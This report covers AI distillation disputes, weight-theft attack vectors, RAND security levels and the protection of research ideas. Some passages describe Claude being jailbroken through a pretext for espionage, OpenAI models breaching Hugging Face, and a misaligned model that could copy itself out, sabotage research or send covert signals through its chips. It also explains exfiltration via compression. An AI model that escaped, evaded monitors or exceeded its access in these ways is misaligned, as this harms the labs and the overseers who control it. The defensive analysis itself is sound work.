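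A small set of worked solutions late in training can greatly improve a model's reasoning, so the amount of distilled data alone doesn't determine how much a rival gains. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, most of which taught the model general language and knowledge. Ten billion distilled tokens would be less than a tenth of one percent of that total.

"Core" is therefore too strong if it means that these companies could not build good models without distillation. More plausibly, they design and train the base model themselves and use answers from American models as a shortcut to skills such as reasoning and coding. It is still unclear how much later their models would appear without that shortcut, because the strictest safeguards are only a few months old.

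### Countermeasures and their cost to honest users

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* summarises several signs of a campaign listed in the advisory. An account may run day and night without the pauses of a human user, or a new subscription may hit its usage limit almost at once. Groups of accounts may act in sync, or their identifying data may suddenly change. The agencies recommend stricter identity checks and closer monitoring. They also want labs, cloud companies and resellers to share what they see, because a campaign spread over several services can look like ordinary use on each.

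Another suggested defense is to make the model's answers less useful for training. A lab can shorten the reasoning, vary the style, or add controlled random noise to the outputs. The noise makes copying harder but can also make the answers less accurate.

More controversially, the agencies advise labs to send suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling them. A distiller who knew could open another account. The Next Web objects that an honest customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. The agencies want labs to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, but a lab can only do so if it recognises these users. An evaluator who unknowingly tested the weaker model could wrongly report that the stronger one lacks a dangerous skill.

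When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it told users whenever it handed a suspected distillation request to an older model. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a separate category of safeguards, which the launch post did not mention, covered requests about developing frontier language models. After a backlash, Anthropic made the hidden safeguards visible and apologised. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it said that hiding them had let it release the model quickly with few false alarms, but called this "the wrong tradeoff".

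On 12 October Anthropic reported that newer measures had cut the amount of reasoning that distillers extracted by 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The company had:

- stopped new accounts from rewriting certain earlier parts of a conversation, and older models with weaker protections from reading the reasoning of newer ones
- trained a two-stage filter to spot attempts to extract reasoning
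- banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of a campaign
- begun charging for some blocked requests, so that repeated attempts cost money.

KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes that Anthropic measured the reduction itself, on its own platform. Distillers may have moved to other American models. According to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*, Anthropic admits that it doesn't know how long the measures will work against new techniques.

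These defenses cause problems for honest users. Several developers had to change their software because it edited earlier turns of a conversation, for example to shorten a long exchange. Customers can also be charged for legitimate requests that the filter blocks by mistake. Anthropic puts the false alarm rate below 0.1%, but if distillation is rare, even a low rate can mean that many of the blocked requests are honest. Suppose 1,000 requests in a million come from distillers and the filter catches them all. A false alarm rate of 0.1% would also block 999 of the 999,000 honest requests, so about half of all blocked requests would be honest. Anthropic says it has also turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

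### Espionage, breach of contract or ordinary practice?

Labs routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and the US agencies do not object to that. In July 2026, China's commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and it called the US accusations baseless, a double standard and "artificial intelligence hegemonism", according to The News International's *China vs US tech rivalry escalates*. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy had dismissed similar charges in April as "pure slander".

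The comparison is weaker where the developer has given permission. DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that expressly allows distillation, so an American company that trains on R1's answers does not violate the licence. Anthropic's terms forbid what it accuses the Chinese companies of doing. The ministry's charge of a double standard is stronger when applied to how labs gathered their own training data. Johnson (2026) notes in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* that ownership of the data in AI systems is contested.

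Nearly all of the alleged conduct is breach of contract, and the fake accounts look like fraud. The House committee on China wants to go further and have the Commerce Department "treat model extraction as industrial espionage", according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The secrecy and scale of the campaigns support the comparison.

The law fits less well, because trade-secret law protects information that its owner keeps secret, and a lab sells its model's answers to anyone who accepts its terms. Hidden reasoning is more likely to qualify, since labs try to withhold it. Economic espionage would also require proof that the company knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit, and the advisory infers only that the Chinese government probably knew. A jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage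 in January 2026, but the judge threw out those convictions in August for lack of such proof. On the public evidence, fraud and breach of contract describe the copying better than espionage, which remains an accusation.

### Sanctions and the House bill

In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House promised to share information with AI companies and explore ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. In July its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then warned that sanctions and places on the Entity List "will be on the table", according to The Indian Express' *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes*. The Entity List is a trade blacklist that restricts a company's access to American technology. Moonshot denied that distillation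 explained K3's performance, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

The White House decided against blacklisting DeepSeek for allegedly helping China's military and intelligence services because it wanted to avoid raising tensions before a meeting between President Trump and President Xi Jinping, Collins (2026) reported in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence*. By 15 October, the government had not blacklisted any Chinese model developer over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The Commerce Department's rule of 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips abroad, whether or not they distil. Sanctions could make the next distillation campaign more expensive, but they cannot remove capabilities from a model people have already downloaded.

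Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, on 15 April. According to a summary by FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, it would order an assessment of foreign attacks on closed American models, create a public list of attackers, and authorise sanctions and Entity List placement.

Critics mostly accept the bill's aim but dispute its definition of extraction. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, calls the bill a good vehicle but says the definition relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service. Companies write these terms themselves and can change them, so who faces federal sanctions could depend on a private contract. Critics cited by 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also want the government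 to publish a summary of the evidence against each company it lists, rather than rely on what AI companies disclose.

The last confirmed step came on 22 April, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to 0. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it on 15 November. Unless the bill becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

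## How could model weights be stolen, and what would keep a state from taking them?

RAND's 2024 study describes 38 attack vectors, which are distinct ways to get closer to stealing a model's weights, and groups them into nine categories.

| Family | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Hackers exploit a known flaw in software that the lab has not updated |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | A caller posing as IT support persuades an employee to reveal a password |
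| Undermining access control | 4 | A supplier builds a secret backdoor into a login system |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | A researcher leaves a second copy of the weights on a poorly protected server |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | A rival trains its own model on the lab's answers (distillation) |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Spies reconstruct data from the signals a computer gives off |
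| Physical access | 7 | A visitor plugs a malicious device into a lab computer |
| Supply chain | 3 | Hackers tamper with a software library that the lab uses |
| Human intelligence | 5 | A foreign agency gets its own agent hired |

Attackers have already used the vast majority of these routes against real systems. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Others rely on software that hasn't been updated. The break-in at LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, more than two years after a fix came out.

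Weights have also leaked without a break-in, through people who had permission to hold them. RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. Meta's language model appeared online in 2023 after the company shared it with approved researchers. In January 2024, the French developer Mistral confirmed a leak, which it blamed on a customer's employee.

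### How the experts judged each route

RAND asked experts to score the attack vectors from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high) for each class of attacker, from amateurs (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the strongest states (OC5). Each score reflects how likely a single operation is to carry out the attack on an average technology company with only the most basic protection (SL1). For attacks meant to defeat a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts assumed that the company had that defence. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remained, so a 5 doesn't mean that the attacker would probably obtain them.

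The scores are rough because most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND therefore settled on a central judgement for each score. It ignored claims that an attack was infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out.

Eight attack vectors scored 1 for the three weaker classes of attacker but higher for OC4 or OC5. A lab that prepares only for criminals and disgruntled staff could reasonably ignore all eight, but this would leave it vulnerable to a state.

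The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and about the weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about physical intrusion, suppliers and recruited insiders, and most of all about leaked signals and large stocks of zero-days (software flaws unknown to the maker). Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public, which is one reason RAND thinks its scores may be too low. Cost estimates can also understate the threat. A flaw in a web browser may cost $500,000 to find or buy, but a state that already has one can reuse it for very little.

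Repeated attempts also raise the chance of a theft. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Why the size of the file matters

A password fits on a scrap of paper, and the 2,000 pages that Linwei Ding took from Google fitted easily into a cloud account. A frontier model takes up terabytes, and part of one is worth far less than the whole. An intruder who sends it out over the network needs at least

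T = S / (c × r)

where S is the size of the file, c is the compression ratio (how many times smaller the thief can make it) and r is the rate at which data can leave.

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, each stored as a 16-bit (two-byte) number, so the file is 2 terabytes. If an intruder can send 100 gigabytes a day, the transfer takes 20 days. Compressing the file sixteenfold would reduce it to 125 gigabytes, which would take 30 hours to send.

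A longer transfer gives defenders more chances to notice it. If they have a 5% chance of spotting it each day, the 20-day transfer finishes undetected about 36% of the time and the 30-hour one about 94%.

Labs already compress models to make them cheaper to run, usually by a factor of two to four. They can't go much further, because the compressed model still has to answer quickly and well. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) points out that a thief who only needs to get the file out can compress it further, accepting a damaged copy and repairing it later with extra training.

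They tried this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters. They compressed it from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, which they call sixteenfold compression, though it is closer to fourteenfold. After retraining on a billion tokens of text, roughly 0.01% of its original training data, the compressed model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original.

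A version with seven billion parameters did worse. Its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per parameter, but it also got only a twentieth as much repair training. The paper's 160-fold compression figure comes from a 70-billion-parameter Meta model whose compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals. The researchers did not test whether that model still worked. Their results suggest that larger models are easier to compress, but all of these models are far smaller than a frontier model. Sixteenfold compression is therefore a plausible figure for planning, while usable hundredfold compression is a risk that has not been demonstrated.

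Brown and colleagues estimate that compressing model weights could cut the time needed to steal them from months to days. They assume that the intruder already controls the server, can read the weights unencrypted, must disguise them as normal traffic, and has a one in a thousand chance of being detected each day. They leave out the computing needed for compression, which might give the intruder away.

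The products a lab sells also affect how fast data can leave. By the paper's estimates, a customer who reads ten pages of text a day receives 30 kilobytes. One who also gets an image, half an hour of speech and half an hour of video receives about 1.2 gigabytes, nearly 40,000 times as much. A stolen file is easier to hide in this larger volume of outgoing data. The researchers suggest physically separating the machines that hold a language model's weights from those that send finished media to customers.

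They also tested three defences that alter the weights themselves:

- Extra training made a model harder to compress, but only by 3% to 10%.
- A "moving target" defence regularly rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. The researchers found a cheap way to undo this for a single layer, though recovering a whole model seemed much harder.
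- A hidden watermark records where and when a copy was made. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and it survived further training, but nobody tried to remove it deliberately.

Brown and colleagues prefer the watermark because it is cheap and works fairly well. But it only helps after a theft, and only if the owner can examine the stolen copy, which an intelligence service running the model in secret would never allow. A strict limit on outgoing data does more to prevent the theft, and Brown and colleagues call it one of the most straightforward and effective defences. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and cost little, while others thought they wouldn't work and would severely hamper legitimate use.

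### What the first three security levels require

RAND describes a benchmark system for each security level, with the minimum measures experts would expect to find. A measure generally first appears at the lowest level meant to stop attackers who could use the route it blocks, and each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) puts the total at 167.

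SL1 is roughly what a company gets by using modern products sensibly. The company keeps its software reasonably up to date, requires a second proof of identity at login, records who has used sensitive files, and gives new staff basic training. Reputable cloud providers handle much of the physical security. These measures stop only the least capable attackers.

At SL2, a lab applies good industry practice everywhere. It stores weights only on servers, which would end the practice of keeping copies on researchers' laptops, and it tracks every copy. It also encrypts weights in transit, guards the data centres, pays outsiders to look for flaws and keeps qualified security staff available at all times. Insiders remain one of the biggest risks because SL2 isn't designed to stop them.

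At SL3, the level that press reports put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below, a lab assumes that an attacker already has some unexpected access. It reduces the number of people and programs that can reach the weights. People who still have access work through software that lets them run or study the model but makes copying it difficult, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. The lab also runs a programme to detect insiders, plants decoys to catch intruders and hires elite testers who can see its designs and code. At least two independent layers of defence must protect the weights, so that a single mistake doesn't expose them.

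### SL4: trusting hardware over software

At SL4 the opponent is a state agency on a routine mission, with a supply of zero-days and techniques that may be years ahead of public knowledge. RAND therefore no longer relies on software at the most critical points. A limit on how much data may leave, for example, has to be built into hardware, where an intruder who has taken over the operating system can't switch it off. This may mean changing how data centres are set up.

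The lab isolates the machines that store the weights, shields them against eavesdropping and bans personal devices nearby. It uses confidential computing to keep the weights encrypted or isolated while a chip processes them. Its staff regularly try to steal the weights, by hand and with automated tools, and its security team must be able to find zero-days itself. The lab has four independent layers of security instead of the two in SL3.

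Several of the new rules are about people. The lab vets investors and others with influence over it, occasionally tests employees' integrity, and lets the security team refuse compromises that other departments ask for. RAND says this level reduces productivity and convenience much more than the levels below it. Its experts disagreed most about the measures that would reduce them the most.

### SL5: cutting the connection

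SL5 is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the strongest states. Apart from copies that serve customers, the weights sit on a network with no connection to the outside world. Nobody enters without supervision, and even authorized people cannot take large amounts of data out. Engineers prove mathematically that key hardware components do what they should. They also make every answer take the same time, because differences in timing can reveal what a chip is doing. The lab makes critical software and hardware itself or gets them from an extremely reliable source. Executives and people who handle sensitive material get personal protection. RAND also asks for eight independent layers of security.

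Security also takes priority over keeping the service running. If a serious fault stops the isolated system, engineers are not allowed to plug in an outside device to diagnose it, however long the repair takes.

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. Sella Nevo, who led the study, has since called for a national programme to make it possible. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* divides the work into hardware, software, personnel, facilities and support across all of them. The experts RAND consulted disagreed widely about what the higher levels need. A few doubted that any system could hold off the strongest states, while some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker. A lab could therefore spend a great deal on SL5 without knowing whether it was necessary or would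 be enough.

### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), sets out 43 controls in ten families and builds on the catalogue of security controls that US government agencies already use. It concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The acknowledgements include OpenAI's head of security and a deputy head of security at Anthropic, who may not endorse every part of it. Data-centre operators and chip makers are also involved, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

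The draft divides a lab's most sensitive computers into two zones. The larger is an isolated network for developing, training and using models inside the company. It contains smaller "weight enclaves", the only places where machines can work with the weights directly. Every program must pass testing and carry a cryptographic signature before it runs in an enclave, so engineers can't type in new code there and run it. Experiments that AI models design and run take place outside the enclaves, in confined environments.

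Each enclave has to fit inside a single facility, with a physical limit on how much data can leave it by cable. Larger transfers go on encrypted drives under guard. These restrictions could make it impossible to train one model across several sites, because the machines would normally exchange large amounts of data throughout training. Thiergart and colleagues list this among their main open questions. One speculative alternative is to train separately at each site and physically carry the updates between them once a day.

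The buildings follow the rules for rooms where US agencies discuss secret intelligence. They have no windows unless safety codes require them, and no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Visitors pass through pairs of interlocking doors. Two people with the highest internal clearance must be present at all times, and everyone else needs an escort. Metal shielding blocks the faint signals that computers give off, which a nearby spy might use to reconstruct data. Ordinary data centres have little of this. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a review by the think tank FAI, found that current standards rarely recommend enough protection against leaked signals outside classified sites.

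The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a private version of the US government's background questionnaire. People at the middle level must report foreign contacts, those above them must also give notice of travel, and the few who handle the weights accept restrictions on later jobs. A company can't search government intelligence files, though, so the draft leaves open whether private vetting can ever be good enough against a state that recruits or plants employees. Privacy law in California and Illinois may also limit how closely employers can monitor their staff.

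Incoming data is another gap, because a lab that disconnects its computers from the internet still needs fresh text, code and images for training. An attacker can hide instructions or harmful patterns in this material. The draft requires labs to hold all of it in a separate area until automated checks, and sometimes people, have cleared it. According to the draft, no existing check works reliably against a sophisticated attacker.

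The standard would also let each company certify its own sites. The task force asks whether that gives any real assurance compared with government inspection.

### Protecting the weights while a model runs

Encryption protects a file in storage or on its way between machines, but a chip has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. Confidential computing tries to protect the weights while they are in use. The chip checks that its basic software carries a valid signature, then sends the owner of the weights a signed report of what it is running, a step called attestation. If the report is correct, the owner releases the key, and the chip decrypts the weights inside an isolated area that even the administrator of the machine cannot read.

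RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next big step, but it wasn't ready for everyday use in mid-2024. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society what the field should work on, and confidential computing ranked fourth in importance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each backed the idea. Large gaps remain between demonstrations and working systems, partly because chips from different makers lack a common format for attestation and partly because engineers find it hard to investigate faults in an area they can't inspect.

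*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) reports that current graphics processors control access to the weights in their memory but do not encrypt them there, because decrypting them for every calculation would slow the model too much. Someone who can tap the hardware may therefore be able to read them. Thiergart and colleagues note that chip makers' security promises exclude physical attacks, and that isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on a separate processor in the host computer. Every machine that runs part of the model also needs these protections, because one machine without them leaves the model exposed.

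Confidential computing slows a model's answers by about 10% to 20%, and Jain and colleagues say that most models still run without it. They propose a faster but partial protection, software that scatters the weights around the chip's memory so that a raw copy is jumbled. Tests on Llama and Qwen models showed almost no loss of speed. But an intruder who controls the machine's operating system can look up where each piece went, so the method makes theft harder without guaranteeing secrecy.

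A tamper-proof weight module would go further. Banks already use sealed devices that hold secret keys and calculate with them but never release them. RAND recommended developing something similar for AI, which would take in a prompt and return an answer but have no command for handing over the weights. Gekker and colleagues rank it eighth in importance. The module would be much harder to build than a bank's device, because a key is only a few hundred or a few thousand bits long, while the module would have to hold terabytes and either contain enough processors to run the model or connect securely to others that do.

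*Model-Native Computing Architecture* describes two more radical versions of the same idea. In one, the weights work properly only on a single chip, identified by its tiny manufacturing differences. In the other, the weights are burned permanently into the silicon, which would make them very hard to copy but would require new chips for every new model. None of these devices would prevent distillation, which uses only a model's answers. All of them also depend on a trustworthy factory, because an attacker who alters a chip during manufacture can get around its other protections.

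### Can a file in constant use stay secret for years?

Some people who have worked in high-security computing doubt that any lab could keep its weights from a top state for even two years if that state made them one of its main targets. Weights are harder to protect than a secret document locked in a safe because they are in use all day on thousands of chips. Engineers, technicians and suppliers all need access to the weights or to the machines around them. The state can try to get in through any of these people or the suppliers' products, and only one attempt has to succeed.

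Sceptics also worry that labs wouldn't accept the necessary measures. Complete isolation and a trusted source for every component would be so disruptive that a company might adopt something much weaker and treat it as equivalent. A lab that took all these measures could fall behind competitors that didn't. On this view, it makes more sense to prepare for the consequences of theft than to rely on preventing it.

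The best reply is the physical limit on outgoing data, because it still works after other defences have failed. Even an intruder who has bribed an engineer and taken over every server in the enclave can't send the file out faster than the limit allows. Suppose a lab wants the theft of the 2-terabyte model in the earlier example to take two years. If a thief could compress the model sixteenfold, the lab would have to limit outgoing data to about 171 megabytes a day. With hundredfold compression, the limit would be about 27 megabytes a day. By the time the transfer finished, the model would probably be out of date.

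Brown and colleagues estimate that ten pages of text take up 30 kilobytes, so 171 megabytes a day would let about 5,700 people read ten pages each. That could be enough for a research division, particularly if it processed bulky results inside the enclave and sent out only summaries. It would not be enough for a public chatbot, because a hundred million customers reading ten pages a day would receive 3 terabytes, more than the entire model.

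The reply is therefore strong for models a lab keeps to itself but weak for those it sells access to online. Thiergart and colleagues accept this restriction, since their isolated network has no public services. They mainly have in mind a lab that is close to automating its own research and earns more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. Such a lab could still sell a weaker model from less secure machines.

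Even then, the limit covers only data that leaves through the network. A guard could let someone walk out with a drive, the courier between two sites could be a spy, or the device that enforces the limit could have arrived with a backdoor. Each of these is a narrower problem than defending thousands of connected computers, and a lab can assign its best people and checks to it. The sceptics are probably right that nobody can promise to keep a state out indefinitely, and RAND, which defines SL5 cautiously, doesn't promise that.

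### AI as attacker, defender and insider

AI can now do much of the skilled work in a hacking operation. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group had used its Claude model to run an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It said with high confidence that the Chinese state was behind the group. The Chinese embassy in Washington denied involvement.

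Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decision points in each attack. The operators got around Claude's safeguards by pretending to be a security firm testing its clients' defences. Only a small number of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported login details that did not work. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for others to check its account.

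If the estimate is right, a small team could attempt an OC4 operation, which takes about 100 people for a year. If AI did 80% to 90% of that work as well as people do, 10 to 20 people would be enough, which is close to the size of an OC3 criminal group. In practice the team would have to be larger, partly because AI can't recruit an insider in person.

Defenders can use the same skills. A lab can have AI search its own systems for flaws, as Hacktron's researchers did with OpenAI's, before an attacker does. It also has advantages over outsiders, such as the source code and permission to test everything. Gekker and colleagues suggest having AI rewrite old programs in newer languages that rule out whole classes of errors. But finding a flaw doesn't help until someone fixes it everywhere, and the LastPass case shows how long that can take. AI can also write code containing new flaws faster than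 people review it. Whether attackers or defenders gain more will depend heavily on how quickly labs can test and install fixes.

AI could also attack a lab from within. In July 2026, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts AI models and datasets. A model that can break into another company's systems may also be able to attack the computers it runs on. In Gekker and colleagues' interviews, working out how a model might do this ranked among the most cost-effective priorities.

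Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the lab as a kind of insider. Many of the defences against spies would also restrain it. A limit on outgoing data applies whether a hacker or the model is sending it, and requiring signed code stops both from running unapproved programs in the enclave. The metal shielding would also help block messages that an advanced model might be able to send by varying the electrical activity of its own chips.

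A lab can confine a model and record what it does far more closely than it can with an employee, but no background check can predict what the model will do, and many copies may be working at once. The hardest case is a lab that relies on AI to write and review the software protecting the weights. An attacker who could influence that model, perhaps by poisoning its training data, might cause it to miss a flaw that lets the attacker in. The draft standard has no controls specifically for misaligned models yet, though it says later versions probably will.

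## Can research ideas be protected as well as weights?

A physical limit on outgoing data protects weights well because the file is large. A limit of 171 megabytes a day could make stealing a 2-terabyte model take two years, even if the thief compressed it sixteenfold. Under the same limit, a training pipeline of 50,000 lines of code, at about 40 characters a line, is only 2 megabytes and could get out in 17 minutes. Many valuable ideas are much smaller than that, and someone who understands one can remember it and explain it to people outside the lab.

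In RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four things that affect how hard an idea is to guard: its size and complexity, how many people need it for their work, where it is recorded, and whether outsiders can work it out from the product. A subtle training trick may leave no visible sign in the product, but rivals could easily notice and copy the idea of a model that reasons before it answers, and no security measure could have hidden that idea once the product was on sale.

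A lab doesn't have to keep an idea secret forever. Some lose their value within weeks because other researchers find them independently, while others may give a lab an advantage for years.

Researchers have to discuss ideas and try them out in code, so RAND thinks it may be impossible to isolate the ideas completely.

### How RAND studied the problem

The study drew on 20 experts and a review of published work. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten took part remotely in their own time. Eight experts also gave 45-minute interviews. Before the workshop, participants judged which classes of attacker could use each attack vector and how well defences would work. The researchers converted these yes-or-no judgements into scores from 1 to 5, and compared attackers' abilities with the strength of the defences to find security levels that were too weak or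 too strict. They revised a draft after comments from participants and from people at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

Most of the panelists worked in security or had expertise in human intelligence (spying through people). Only one was an AI researcher, so the panel was better qualified to judge how secrets leak than how much secrecy slows research. The published report doesn't include individual scores, so readers can't check how strongly the experts rated a particular route.

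The study lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine families as RAND's study of weights. It carried over 38, some in altered form, and added six:

- getting secrets from former employees
- drawing them out of current staff in seemingly innocent conversation
- watching or listening from outside a building
- hiding recording devices inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a model later passes on secrets.

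Human intelligence, physical access, and unusual access to data or networks (which includes surveillance) account for 25 of the 44 vectors, including five of the six new ones.

The experts judged several routes feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. These include using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems, tricking staff, learning secrets from former employees and tampering with software packages. They work mainly because people and procedures fail, so an attacker needs little technical skill. The experts were most worried about human intelligence, including what employees unknowingly give away at a conference or a party.

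Reading over someone's shoulder is also easier than it sounds. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, in which testers saw sensitive information in 91% of attempts. About half the attempts took less than 15 minutes.

Labs already warn their staff about such methods. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* describes an OpenAI training scenario in which a spy with a child befriends an employee at a playground and asks about work. The company also tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office and to wipe whiteboards in case a cleaner is spying. Researchers often move between labs and take what they know with them. xAI has sued an engineer who went to OpenAI, alleging that he took confidential files.

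### Five levels of protection

RAND designed each insight security level (ISL) to stop the attacker class with the same number. Each ISL includes all the lower ISLs and adds to the measures for protecting weights at the same level. A lab can choose different levels for its weights and its ideas, such as SL4 for weights and ISL2 for ideas.

| Level | Main measures the lab adds | Effect on daily work |
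|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Keeps internal test models off the public internet; switches off macros in office software; watches computers and networks for intruders | Small |
| ISL2 | Encrypts laptops; bans sharing sensitive ideas by text or personal email; trains staff to recognise spying; shares sensitive research only with teams that need it | Small |
| ISL3 | Sets up formal compartments with codewords; labels and tracks documents; bans personal devices and USB drives for AI research; screens new staff and monitors behaviour | Noticeable |
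| ISL4 | Gives each compartment its own encryption keys; requires two people to open the most sensitive material; bans Wi-Fi in secure facilities; searches people as they leave; controls foreign travel and reviews publications | Large |
| ISL5 | Moves the most sensitive work into isolated, shielded facilities; bans remote work; keeps staff in one compartment; requires security clearance or equivalent checks; may house staff on site | Severe |

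Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that many labs may already meet the first two levels, and that ISL3 resembles what security-conscious defence contractors do. A lab would probably need government help to reach ISL4 or ISL5, and preparing the buildings and vetting the staff could take years.

### Handling a training recipe at ISL2 and ISL4

RAND illustrates the levels with an imaginary lab that has found a recipe for training models with much less computing power than its rivals need. Dr Chen, who works on the data team, wants to know how the mix of training data affects the recipe's efficiency. In a lab without compartments, a colleague pastes the full recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop.

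At ISL2, only the training team and people with a specific need can open the team's code repository. Chen asks her manager, who contacts the head of the training team. The team sends her a summary of how the recipe performs with different data, but not the recipe, because she doesn't need it. An intruder who takes over her account gets the summary and the data team's own files. This arrangement relies on managers' judgement, so a helpful colleague could still send her everything.

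At ISL4, two authorised people from the training compartment must approve the request. They send the summary through a secure transfer system, which re-encrypts it with the data compartment's keys and adds a hidden marker identifying Chen's copy. If she uses it in a new document, her computer labels that document as sensitive too and blocks her from copying it anywhere unauthorised. An intruder who controls every server in the data compartment still can't decrypt the training compartment's files.

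RAND's claim that such an intruder would learn nothing about the recipe is slightly too strong, because the summary reveals how the recipe responds to different data. The hidden marker also works only if the lab recovers the leaked copy. If Chen described the summary aloud to a rival, there would be no marker to trace. A member of the training team who had memorised the recipe could also give it away without touching a protected file.

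### Compartmentalisation and its price

Compartmentalisation means dividing information so that each person and system has only the part they need. It limits what an intruder can get from one account and reduces the number of people who can reveal the whole secret. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows an idea has a one in a thousand chance of leaking it each year. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 63% if 1,000 people know the idea, but about 5% if only 50 do.

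An AI assistant with access to all of a company's code can break down these divisions, because it might show an employee in one compartment a technique from another. At ISL4, RAND would bar developers working on sensitive ideas from using outside cloud-based coding assistants. A lab's own assistant would need the same access limits as the person using it, which would make it less useful for work that crosses compartments.

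If a lab divides 100 researchers into five compartments of 20, the number of pairs who can talk freely falls from 4,950 to 950. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect such restrictions to slow research and limit collaboration, particularly at ISL5, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. They don't estimate how much slower the work would be.

Compartments can also lead to duplicated work. One team may spend weeks on a method that another has already found useless, because labs also keep failed experiments secret from rivals, who would find a list of them valuable. Mistakes may also last longer, because a researcher on another team who might recognise a bug can't see the code, and outside reviewers may see even less. ISL4 also includes planting slightly altered training recipes, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its source. A colleague who used one by mistake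 could waste an expensive experiment.

The experts agreed that labs should compartmentalize sensitive ideas and take insider threats seriously, and they largely agreed on ISL1 and ISL2. But some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were necessary or worth the money, while most from the intelligence world considered them essential for defending against a state.

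Measures that would seriously disrupt research and company culture were also highly controversial. Supporters and critics generally agreed that the threat was real and the disruption would be serious, but they differed on whether the extra security was worth it. That depends largely on how long an idea would otherwise stay exclusive, since a lab gains little from building a shielded room to protect an idea that its rivals will probably discover within a month.

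### What vetting checks

A lab also has to decide whom to trust with its ideas. In 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that Google and OpenAI had tightened their screening of staff and job applicants because of fears about Chinese spying. Saxena's *Google, OpenAI Scrutinise Staff Amid Fear of China Spying* describes Strider, a commercial service that collects data on how foreign agencies target companies, such as through recruitment programmes for scientists abroad, and uses it to flag people for closer checks.

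American companies that make weapons or advanced chips have long had to control foreign employees' access to sensitive technology. US law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends adapting these companies' methods to AI labs and matching the checks to the damage a person could do:

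- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government watchlists.
- For people who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities, the lab would also look at regular travel to certain countries, business ties there and continuing contact with their governments or citizens.
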